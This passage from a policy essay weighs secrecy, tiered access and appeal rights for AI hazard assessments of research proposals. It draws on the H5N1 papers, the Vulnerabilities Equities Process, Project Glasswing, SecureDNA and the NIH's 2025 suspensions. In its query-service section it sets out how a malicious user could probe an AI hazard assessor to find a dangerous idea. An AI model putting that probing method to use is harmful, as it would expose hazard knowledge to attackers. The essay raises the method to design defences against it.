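The most obvious drawback of classifying an assessment is that scientists can't avoid a danger they haven't been told about. If US officials had classified the warning about mirror bacteria in 2023, they could have stopped federal grants for the work, but they couldn't have told most biologists why. Researchers in Japan, China and Europe would have had no reason to stop. A secret assessment can still protect people if the government controls nearly all the money and equipment for a field, as it once did for nuclear weapons, but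 no government has that much control over biology.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Any dairy scientist could fix the yogurt assessment, but few have security clearances. The order encourages people who lawfully hold classified information to challenge its classification, and an interagency appeals panel can overrule the agency concerned. That helps when a cleared reader notices the problem, but the microbiologist is most likely to notice it and would probably not be allowed to read the file or, in an appeal, the evidence against them. An error in a classification guide could spread further, because staff would copy it into every new document that relied on the guide.

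Whether something needs to be secret is also a matter of judgment, and cleared officials disagree about it. Harper describes the State Department approving the release of documents that the CIA insisted on keeping secret. Officials have more reason to fear blame for a leak than for an unnecessary secret, so they probably err toward secrecy even when they act in good faith.

Collecting the assessments in one place creates another risk. An agency that holds every high-scoring proposal, ranked by danger and with reasons attached, has a list of possible weapons. A foreign spy would want that list more than any single proposal, and the agency's own government might be tempted to use it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its secret program. Other countries could not tell whether a classified American list was for defense, and some might start their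 own programs in response.

### Software flaws as a model

The US government already has a procedure for a similar conflict. When an intelligence agency discovers an unknown flaw in a common computer program, it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone. Or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers, which leaves Americans exposed to anybody else who finds it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the procedure for choosing between the two. The White House published its charter in November 2017, and it works roughly like this:

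1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs, and recommends telling the manufacturer or keeping the flaw.
2. The secretariat alerts the other member agencies within one working day. Those with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement among themselves, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It includes the intelligence agencies, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and State.
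4. If the decision is to disclose, the manufacturer should hear within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement and military operations against how widely people use the program, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it.

In the best-known failure of secrecy, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which the agency had used for years. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The group published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix. The US government later blamed North Korea.

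Other secrets last longer. In a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 exploits for unknown software flaws, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders independently find about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At that rate, keeping a flaw secret would be fairly safe in the short run. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so the estimate is probably too low now, and the same tools should also reduce how long secrets about research hazards last.

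A similar board could decide what happens to classified hazard assessments. Agencies that fund research and protect public health would vote alongside the security agencies. The board would have to decide by a deadline, and every decision to keep an assessment secret would expire unless the board renewed it. The board should also favor disclosure more than is the practice for software, because the United States lawfully uses software flaws against its adversaries but has no lawful offensive use for a new way to make a pathogen worse. For biology, the only good reason to keep an assessment secret is that publishing it would help attackers more than defenders.

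That reason is often stronger than it is for software, because no company can send out a fix for a biological virus. Private warnings would also be harder for the board to give. Software normally has one manufacturer, which can be told about a flaw in private, but the people who need a warning about a line of research may work in forty laboratories in a dozen countries.

The existing process has weaknesses that a copy should avoid. The NSA, which gains from keeping flaws, runs the secretariat. Agencies can keep some flaws out of the process because of agreements with foreign partners or the companies that sold the flaws. The process also rests on executive policy, so a president could end it. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep, but it didn't publish how many it was still keeping. A board for research hazards could publish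 how many assessments it had released and how many it was keeping secret without naming any project.

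## Giving access to some people and not others

A board that can only publish an assessment or keep it secret will sometimes find both options bad. Under tiered access, different groups see different amounts of the same assessment. A few experts might read the full reasons for a flag, while other laboratories get a summary and the public gets statistics. Somebody then has to decide who counts as an expert and stop the experts' copies from spreading.

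Nobody appears to have tried giving only some people access to AI assessments of research proposals. The best evidence comes from a 2011–12 dispute over two bird flu papers, where all the reviewers were human, and from the handling of software flaws that AI models found in 2026.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams with NIH funding found that H5N1, a bird flu virus, could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. The virus rarely infected people, but nearly 60% of the known patients had died. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other to *Nature*.

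The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to assess both manuscripts. According to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board wanted the journals to publish the main finding, because health officials needed to know that a pandemic was possible, but to leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was unanimous, and board members called it unprecedented in the life sciences. In December 2011, the health department passed it on as a non-binding request.

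The government also promised a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to the cuts on condition that it did so, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

US officials tried to build this second tier and couldn't. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to look for a solution. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The meeting's report gives three main reasons why selective access wouldn't work:

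- No system for it existed. A new one would need international agreement on security, on who qualified, on who was in charge and on who would be liable for a leak.
- The people who needed the details worked in many countries and many kinds of institution, so keeping the details confidential among them would be close to impossible.
- The methods weren't new, and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed.

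The group agreed that redaction wasn't viable for these two papers because health agencies needed the findings urgently. It preferred full publication after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public.

Selective access did work for the meeting itself. The participants read the full and redacted versions under tight security, apparently without a leak. But they needed the details only long enough to form an opinion, while laboratories that track flu would have had to keep them for years and use them in daily work. Giving reviewers access is much easier than giving it to everyone who could use the information.

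NSABB met again on March 29–30 to consider revised manuscripts, additional data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the research in the near term and might improve flu monitoring. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information they needed, and would cooperate less. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was immediately useful to an attacker, and that health agencies weren't equipped to benefit from it soon. Both sides saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

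A change of three votes would have produced a tie, so a slightly different panel could have given the opposite advice about the same text. The lack of a workable second tier may also have affected the vote. In November the board could recommend a compromise, but by March the realistic options for each paper were close to full publication or nothing. Some of the twelve might have preferred the compromise if it had still been available. In February the board's chair had said he was disappointed that the Geneva meeting hadn't agreed to publish redacted versions soon, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (2012), a chronology for members of the treaty banning biological weapons.

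### A license to publish

The Dutch government separately claimed a say over Fouchier's paper. Many officials wanted to block it but had no law that let them, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to European export controls, meant to stop the spread of weapons technology, and decided that Fouchier needed a license to send his manuscript to a journal outside the European Union.

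Fouchier at first said he would publish without an export license. According to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. Within days he applied under protest, and the government granted the license on April 27, 2012. Both papers were published by the end of June.

Erasmus challenged the export license requirement in court on principle. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, which meant that similar studies would need permits too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In summer 2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam threw out that ruling because Erasmus had already received its license and so had nothing to sue about. The appeals court did not decide whether the work was basic research, which the export rules exempt.

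Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the license requirement still applied. He thought an article in a Dutch journal formally shouldn't need a license, although readers abroad could see it within minutes. It was also unclear whether conference talks needed one, and Fouchier had first announced his results at a conference in Malta. The academy had proposed a permanent independent commission to advise scientists on such questions. The government refused in 2014, saying its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

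An export license is a poor tool for tiered access. The Dutch could allow or block the paper's export, but they had no system for choosing its readers. They also weren't bound by the American vote. If a Dutch funder's AI explained in technical detail how a project could make a pathogen more dangerous, emailing that explanation to a reviewer in Boston could presumably require a license too.

### Redacted reports

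Redaction is the simplest form of tiered access. For the yogurt proposal, the public version of the assessment might reveal that the assessor flagged a method for keeping bacteria stable. It would leave out which step caused concern and which harmful species the method might work on.

Redaction fails when readers can work out what was removed, as the Geneva group expected them to do with the bird flu papers. AI makes this easier because readers can use a language model trained on the literature to identify the likely missing step. Redaction protects an unpublished measurement much better than it protects a new use of a familiar technique.

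A reader also can't tell whether the funder cut a dangerous detail or an embarrassing mistake. A partial remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to a long text. In April 2026, Anthropic published a hash in place of the details of software flaws that nobody had fixed yet, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had that exact text in April.

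A funder could attach a hash of the full assessment to the redacted one. An auditor who later received the full file could then check that nobody had rewritten it. But if the hidden text is short, an attacker can compute the hashes of thousands of guesses and look for a match. To prevent this, the funder should add a long random number to the text before hashing it.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes something similar for AI companies' research findings. Under what the paper calls responsive access, companies would store their findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps would let scientists who hold back a result prove later that they had it first, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to publish quickly.

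### Graded disclosure to vetted evaluators

Outside experts can check an assessment properly only if they see more than the public does. The closest template for how much more to show them comes from the testing of AI models before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can put questions to a model and read its answers, with minimal information about it. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information. At the third, they can examine and retrain the whole model, and they get comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it.

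In the yogurt case, a reviewer at the first level might see the score and be able to submit test proposals to the assessor. A reviewer at the second might also see the written reasons, the threshold and the assessor's past error rates. A reviewer at the third would get the proposal itself and the full instructions, and could rerun the assessment with a different model.

A review is nearly worthless if the reviewers have too little access. Charnock and colleagues expect fuller access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand what the results mean. Reviewers also need enough time. Two outside groups, one of them the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a funder gave a microbiologist one afternoon to review fifty flagged proposals, it would get a formal sign-off with little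 judgment behind it.

The main danger of giving evaluators more access is that they will leak what they learn. Those who work for several companies can carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to, and malicious ones can copy what they see. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and rooms where people read documents under supervision. These make deliberate leaks riskier for the evaluator, but evaluators will still remember any dangerous ideas they read. A funder should therefore reserve the third level for very few people, and probably for cases where reviewers at the second level disagree.

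### A service that answers questions

In structured access, the developer keeps the system and lets people use it under restrictions. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews to trace how AI researchers came to this idea. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the weaker versions. Other researchers built a comparable model before OpenAI released the strongest version. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let approved users send it text. This let OpenAI monitor how people used the model and cut off their access.

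A funder could offer its hazard assessor in the same way. The microbiologist would submit a draft and get back a flag or a score. They wouldn't see the assessor's instructions, the model or anyone else's proposals. The funder would log every question and limit how many each person could ask.

Restricting access to some people works better for a tool than for information. OpenAI could stop a user from generating more text by closing their account. A funder can also close an account on a hazard assessor, but it can't take back the answers the user has already received, and those may be the dangerous part.

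Suppose a malicious user has a list of 1,000 ideas, one of which is truly dangerous, but doesn't know which. Finding it would normally take expertise or experiments. With a reliable assessor, the user could find it in at most 1,000 questions. If the service accepts proposals that combine many ideas, and flags the whole proposal when any part is dangerous, ten answers are enough, because each one halves the list. Scores reveal more than flags do, because a user can change one detail at a time and see whether each change raises the score. If the service refuses to answer only when an idea is dangerous, the user can also infer the danger from a refusal.

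False flags give some protection against this. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, five of them dangerous, a flagged proposal had about a one in eleven chance of being dangerous, so an attacker who copied one would usually waste their time. If the developers cut the false flag rate from 5% to 0.5%, there would be about five false flags and five correct ones, so a flag would be right about half the time. Making the assessor more accurate therefore helps attackers as well as honest researchers.

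The funder can reduce the leak by returning only a flag, capping the number of questions per project, and having people review long runs of near-identical drafts. These measures make the service less useful to the microbiologist, who wants to know which change would lower the score. A reasonable compromise is to allow a few automated checks per proposal and leave further questions to a human adviser, who can ask why someone wants to know.

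### Screening without showing the data

In a query service, the operator reads every proposal. Cryptography can prevent this in some cases. The best working example is SecureDNA, a free system for companies that make DNA to order. The companies want to know if an order matches a known hazard, but their customers' designs are confidential. The list of hazards is sensitive too, because an attacker could use it to choose what to order.

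SecureDNA lets the two sides compare their data without either one showing it. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number, x. It picks a random number r and sends out x^r, which hides x.
2. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key k, together return x^(rk). They never learn x, and no single server has the whole key.
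3. The company's software undoes r, which leaves x^k. This works as a fingerprint of the piece that nobody can make without the servers' help.
4. A database holds fingerprints of all the hazards, which its operators made with the same key. If x^k is among them, the order contains a match.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover x from x^r, or k from x^k, in the kind of arithmetic used here. So the company learns whether its order matched, the servers don't learn what the order was, and a thief who copied the database would have only a list of fingerprints.

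The secrecy still depends on limiting the number of questions, because a company that could test unlimited pieces could rebuild much of the hazard list. Alan Sherman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and colleagues found a weakness in this limit that could be exploited without breaking the underlying cryptography. In the version they examined, the servers couldn't verify who was contacting them, so an attacker with help from a corrupted server could get around the limit. The developers fixed this in a later version.

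The method is hard to extend from DNA to research ideas because it looks for exact matches. SecureDNA partly handles altered sequences by adding likely variants to its list in advance. But a research idea can be worded in many ways. "Surviving drying and heat" and "shelf life" can describe the same experiment but would have completely different fingerprints.

An AI model has to process text to judge its meaning, but it could do so inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. The tools would hide the yogurt proposal from the funder's technicians, but they wouldn't stop the answers from revealing information the assessor holds.

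### Software flaws in 2026

The closest current test of tiered access is in software security. Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the program's maker privately, wait for a fix, and then publish the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. In 2026, AI strained this practice by finding flaws much faster than people could fix them.

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

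By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and fixing them was now the slow part. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, choosing ones where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

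That is a sensible rule when places are scarce, but it favors organizations that are already large. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest tools. Its roughly 200 partners were a fraction of one percent of that number. It also expected other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so everyone outside the program had about that long to prepare without the best tool.

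Euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model was finding, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Japan, Australia and Britain asked for briefings. British banks got the model at the end of April, as Computer Weekly reported, about three weeks after the American launch partners.

The US government then overrode the company's choices about access. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about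 a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, and had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anyone who relies on tiered access to a hazard assessor could lose it just as suddenly.

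#### If word gets out before the fix

Coordinated disclosure depends on everyone involved keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in a programming language used by millions of websites, and word spreads while the developers are still working on the fix. Attackers wouldn't yet know where in the code the flaw was, but website owners would have no fix to install.

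Even a rumor can help an attacker in such a case. Someone who hears that a particular program has a serious flaw can use an AI model to search for it without the original report. Similarly, a leaked flag on a research project would contain no instructions, but a capable reader could learn from it which project to examine more closely.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

People told about a software flaw usually have to keep it secret for only weeks or months, because a fix ends most of the need for secrecy. Many dangerous research directions have no fix, so the secret has to last until somebody develops a defense, which may never happen. If a secret has a 1% chance of leaking each month, it has about a 3% chance of leaking within three months and a 70% chance within ten years. An arrangement that works well for software could therefore fail almost completely for mirror bacteria, even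 if the same people took the same care.

Some biological hazards have a fix. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA companies use to screen orders would often miss them. They warned the software's makers in confidence, and most of the products improved before the paper came out. The team then left the most sensitive data and code with IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit, which reviews researchers' requests and gives different levels of access. This arrangement is close to what NSABB asked for in 2012. It was easier to set up because only a few organizations needed the warning and they could act on it by updating their software.

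Before choosing tiered access for an assessment, a funder can ask whether a small group could remove the danger within a known period. If so, it makes sense to tell that group first and publish later. If not, restricting access mostly delays the choice between publishing the assessment and keeping it secret.

### Who does the vetting, and who gets left out

The most detailed public rules for deciding who gets access are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which in October replaced a single level of access with three tiers. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to individuals with a paid account and a government photo ID. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two days. The middle tier is for people who test defenses by attacking them with permission, and only organizations can apply. The highest covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic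 reviews each applicant together with the US government.

These rules are much more open than the invitations in April. The criteria are published, and people who fail can apply again after seven days. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A power company abroad that wants the highest tier also needs approval from a government that may not be friendly to its own. The trusted-access programs for biology likewise leave the decision to the AI company.

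The burden falls most heavily on small applicants, because much of the work is the same for a firm of five people as for one of 5,000. A testing firm with an industry accreditation can use it as proof. A firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. For the upper tiers, every applicant also needs background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on its network traffic. None of these requirements is unreasonable for a tool that can break into computers.

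A small laboratory would face a similar problem with hazard assessments. A large university could employ a security officer and qualify to see the full reasons for flags in its field, while a four-person group at a teaching college would get the redacted version. The small group might spend two years on a project that better-connected groups had already dropped as too dangerous, or give up a harmless one because it couldn't see how weak the objections were. People with full access would also read about unpublished ideas before anyone else, which is a large advantage in a competitive field.

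Money can reduce the gap a little, but only for people who can pass the vetting. Anthropic's August fund of $35 million in usage credits helps open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's warning that attackers may target regions with weaker defenses, which puts developing countries at particular risk. The fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that rich countries had to find a way to help, because the financial system is too interconnected for weak links. She also noted that there is no world organization for cybersecurity.

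In biology, the excluded countries may be the ones that supply the samples. Both bird flu teams had received their viruses through a WHO network. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had just agreed that countries would share flu viruses and get a share of the benefits, and WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this deal. Indonesia had stopped sending samples in 2007 because it feared it couldn't afford the vaccines others made from them. A country that can't read what scientists learned from the viruses it sent has a similar reason to stop, and everybody would then take longer to find out about the next dangerous strain.

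An independent body seems better placed to do the vetting than a company or a single government. Anthropic has suggested that such a body might, in the medium term, be the ideal place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, and IBBIS already does vetting on a small scale. A body that vets access to hazard assessments should publish its criteria and set itself deadlines. It could also let a national public health institute vouch for small laboratories in its country and give them a supervised place to read, so that they wouldn't each have to buy their own security. The Geneva meeting showed that people from many countries can read a dangerous file in one room, which costs far less than securing a copy in every laboratory.

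## Notice, reasons and appeal for flagged researchers

Suppose a funder's AI assessor reads 10,000 proposals, 10 of which are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 dangerous proposals and about 100 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve flagged researchers have a harmless project.

What happens to flagged researchers depends on notice and appeal. Notice means telling a researcher that a flag exists and what it is based on. An appeal is a review by someone who did not make the flag and has the power to reverse it.

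### How many mistakes an appeal fixes

Suppose also that the expert who hears appeals clears 90% of the harmless projects and 10% of the dangerous ones. The table shows the results for an average year, calculated entirely from invented inputs.

| Who gets a review | Wrong flags removed | Wrong flags left | Dangerous projects released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% of flagged researchers | 27 | 73 | 0.3 |
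| Everyone | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Everyone, and two experts must agree to release | 81 | 19 | 0.1 |

If every flagged researcher appeals, nearly half of the flags that remain are correct, but if only 30% appeal, the share is about one in nine, which is hardly better than before any appeals.

A full appeal would release 0.9 dangerous projects a year. The assessor already misses one, so the appeal would almost double the number that get through. It would also release 100 harmless projects for every dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the worst outcome is a contaminated laboratory, but perhaps not if it is a pandemic. Requiring two experts to approve each release would raise the ratio to 900 to one if their mistakes were independent. Experts from the same field will share some blind spots, so the real improvement would be smaller.

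An appeal rate of 30% may be optimistic. According to the health policy group KFF, in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of the care requests that Medicare Advantage insurers in the US had denied, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Researchers also have reasons not to appeal, since the funder will judge their next application and dropping the flagged experiment is usually quicker than defending it.

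It therefore seems better to have experts review every flag automatically. If two experts each spend five hours on each of the 109 files, the total is 1,090 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. A funder that handles 10,000 proposals can manage that workload.

### The NIH suspensions of 2025

In the most relevant recent case, people rather than AI flagged the research. In May 2025, a presidential order told agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on June 18, said NIH would notify affected researchers and institutions but would accept no requests for exceptions for projects it deemed to meet the order's definition, so researchers would have no appeal. NIH also gave everyone it funded until June 30 to search their own work for projects it had missed.

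By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025). NIH had flagged 12 of these under the part of the definition that covers making a microbe resistant to treatment. By the group's account, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others tried to weaken the bacterium. In a letter to the White House, NIH listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

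Some NIH experts had thought part of this work was safe. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overrode them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a social media post in which NIH defended this. NIH said its leadership had asked its infectious disease institute for every project that could fall under the definition. The staff found those projects but then "inappropriately" decided which ones met the definition and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision to come under the new federal policy.

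This defense has some merit, since staff who have funded a field for years may be too lenient with it, and pausing first and deciding later can be sensible when the danger is urgent. But it fits badly with the June notice, which referred to suspending projects "meeting the definition". According to NIH, nobody with the authority to decide had yet determined whether these projects met it. The staff's judgment in the researchers' favor didn't count, and the researchers couldn't ask anyone else for another judgment. Treatment Action Group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so its view of the science deserves some caution, but this problem is visible in NIH's own statements.

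NIH also won't lift the temporary pause until the new policy is in operation, and there was no public sign of that by early December 2026, about 17 months after the suspensions. Tuberculosis bacteria take weeks to form a visible colony, and many junior scientists work on one- or two-year contracts, so a laboratory that loses its team can't simply resume where it stopped. For a small group, a pause this long may be as damaging as a refusal, so an appeal without a deadline wouldn't have helped much.

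### The British funding call

In 2026 CRANE, a British cybersecurity network, let an AI system reject grant applicants and then backed down. The system judged merit rather than hazard, but the applicants were in much the same position as flagged researchers. The network had about £580,000 of public money to distribute in grants of up to £50,000. Its call for proposals said that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions (CRANE, 2026).

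The tool rejected half the proposals before any person saw them, Times Higher Education reported on September 25. The panel could make the final ranking, as promised, but only of the proposals the tool had not rejected. An applicant could reasonably have taken that promise to mean that AI would only help the reviewers.

The call described no way to appeal. Academics complained publicly, and within ten days of the first report CRANE had committed to reviewing all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). This was better than an individual appeal in one respect, because a fault in the assessor can also affect applicants who never complain, and the new review included them.

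Publicity is a poor substitute for an appeal when the flag is about danger, though. An applicant whom an AI rejected on merit can complain to a newspaper and expect sympathy, but a microbiologist who publicly disputes a hazard flag also tells future employers that an assessor thought their work could hurt people.

Funders will be tempted to try this again. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds the network, has promised to cut grant processing times sharply by 2031. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) quotes the funder's explanation that some calls attract very many applications and have low success rates. CRANE's applicants also had to describe any dual-use risks and security sensitivities, so a similar tool could screen for hazards at the same time.

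### Appeals in US dual-use policy

US policy used to give flagged researchers a limited right of appeal. The 2014 policy on dual-use research required universities to have an appeal process, according to *Institutional Discussion on OSTP's Recent Report on DURC* (2024), a presentation by COGR, an association of research universities. Researchers could appeal when their university's review committee decided that a project was dual-use research of concern, the policy's term for its most worrying category. The policy covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiments.

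The 2024 policy kept the appeal and covered far more research. NIH expected the number of projects needing committee review to rise from hundreds to thousands. The policy left open several questions that COGR raised, including whether researchers could appeal only the category or also the safety conditions a committee imposed, and whether the funding agency would have the final say on the category. If it did, a successful appeal at the university might have no effect.

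This version of the appeal had almost no time to work. NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from May 6, 2025, but the presidential order that led to its replacement came out the day before.

The policy of July 2026 replaces both earlier ones and includes no appeal. The government could argue that the new review body already serves this purpose. If an agency employee flags the yogurt project, outside experts and officials who had no part in the flag review the file, and they can ask the microbiologist for more information. The 2025 suspensions included no such second review. But the body can only make recommendations, so it can't reverse a decision. If it concludes that a project is banned research, the policy gives the researcher no one else to ask for a review.

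Researchers would often have good arguments against a flag. The United States Government policy excludes results that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". It also calls for weighing the value of developing medicines and vaccines against the potential harm. A tuberculosis researcher could argue both points, but the policy doesn't require anyone to respond.

The review body's procedures or the agencies' guidance could still provide for an appeal. The policy also does not stop a university from keeping the appeal process it set up under the 2014 rules, but that process would bind only the university's own committee.

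A researcher accused of breaking the policy may be better protected than one who follows it. General federal rules on barring people from government awards require written notice and a chance to contest the proposed ban, normally within 30 days. If those rules apply to the policy's five-year funding ban, a researcher accused of hiding a dangerous project could contest the ban, but one who honestly declared a harmless project and was wrongly flagged would have no such right.

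### What the US Constitution requires

The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The usual test of how much process is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits, and the government stopped them after an exchange of letters, without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

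- how much the decision matters to the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to make mistakes, and how far a better one would reduce them
- what the better procedure would cost the government, in money and in its other aims

Eldridge lost. One reason was that disability decisions usually rested on doctors' written reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable.

The same test seems to favor flagged researchers much more. A grant may pay a whole laboratory's salaries for years. In the example at the start of this section, 100 of 109 flags are wrong, and a review by two experts removes 81 of the wrong flags and takes about half a year of one person's work. The government has a strong interest in preventing a disaster, but it can keep the worrying experiment on hold during the review. GPT-4.1's inconsistent ratings of biology papers also suggest that the written evidence is weaker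 than a medical report.

The test applies only when the government takes something that the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a college didn't rehire a teacher after his one-year contract ended. The Supreme Court held that a person needs a legitimate claim of entitlement to a benefit, not just a hope of getting it. Someone applying for a new grant therefore probably has no protected property. A researcher with an existing grant has a somewhat better case, but the grant normally belongs to the university, and courts don't treat every broken funding promise as a constitutional matter. Damage to reputation isn't enough by itself, but a government label that also shuts someone out of their profession might be.

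So most of the 100 wrongly flagged applicants couldn't use *Mathews* in court, but it is a sensible guide for a funder that wants to treat them fairly.

#### Secret scores in Houston

The closest American case on secret scores is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each one had improved students' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. A private company owned the software and treated its methods as trade secrets. The teachers' expert had more information than the teachers did but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

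The judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but allowed the one about fair procedure to go to trial. Teachers with a protected interest in their jobs had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct, and the district didn't check them either. Correcting one teacher's score was also difficult, because it could change everyone else's. The company was entitled to keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

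A funder that buys a hazard assessor from an AI company could face the same choice. The ruling is weak authority because a single trial judge made it before a trial that never took place, but its reasoning is persuasive.

Verification would help less with a language model, though. The funder could store the exact prompt and model version and rerun them on request. If the yogurt proposal scored 0.81 again, that would rule out a clerical error but wouldn't show that drying yogurt bacteria is dangerous. The microbiologist needs to challenge the judgment, which requires the written reasons and a person who understands dairy science.

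#### Which court to go to

Researchers who want to sue over a federal grant may now have to go to two courts. A trial judge in Boston had ruled that NIH's cancellation of hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity and gender, was unlawful, as were the policy documents behind it. In August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court put the ruling on the cancellations on hold, because such claims probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. It left the ruling against the policy documents in place. Both votes were 5 to 4, with only Justice Amy Coney Barrett in the majority each time.

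By this reasoning, an ordinary federal court would hear a challenge to an AI assessor's instructions or threshold, because it would be a challenge to a policy. The Court of Federal Claims would hear a demand to restore one flagged project's funding. That court mainly awards money and generally can't order an agency to withdraw a label. The university, rather than the researcher, would probably have to sue there because the grant is in its name, and a university that depends on NIH funding may not want to.

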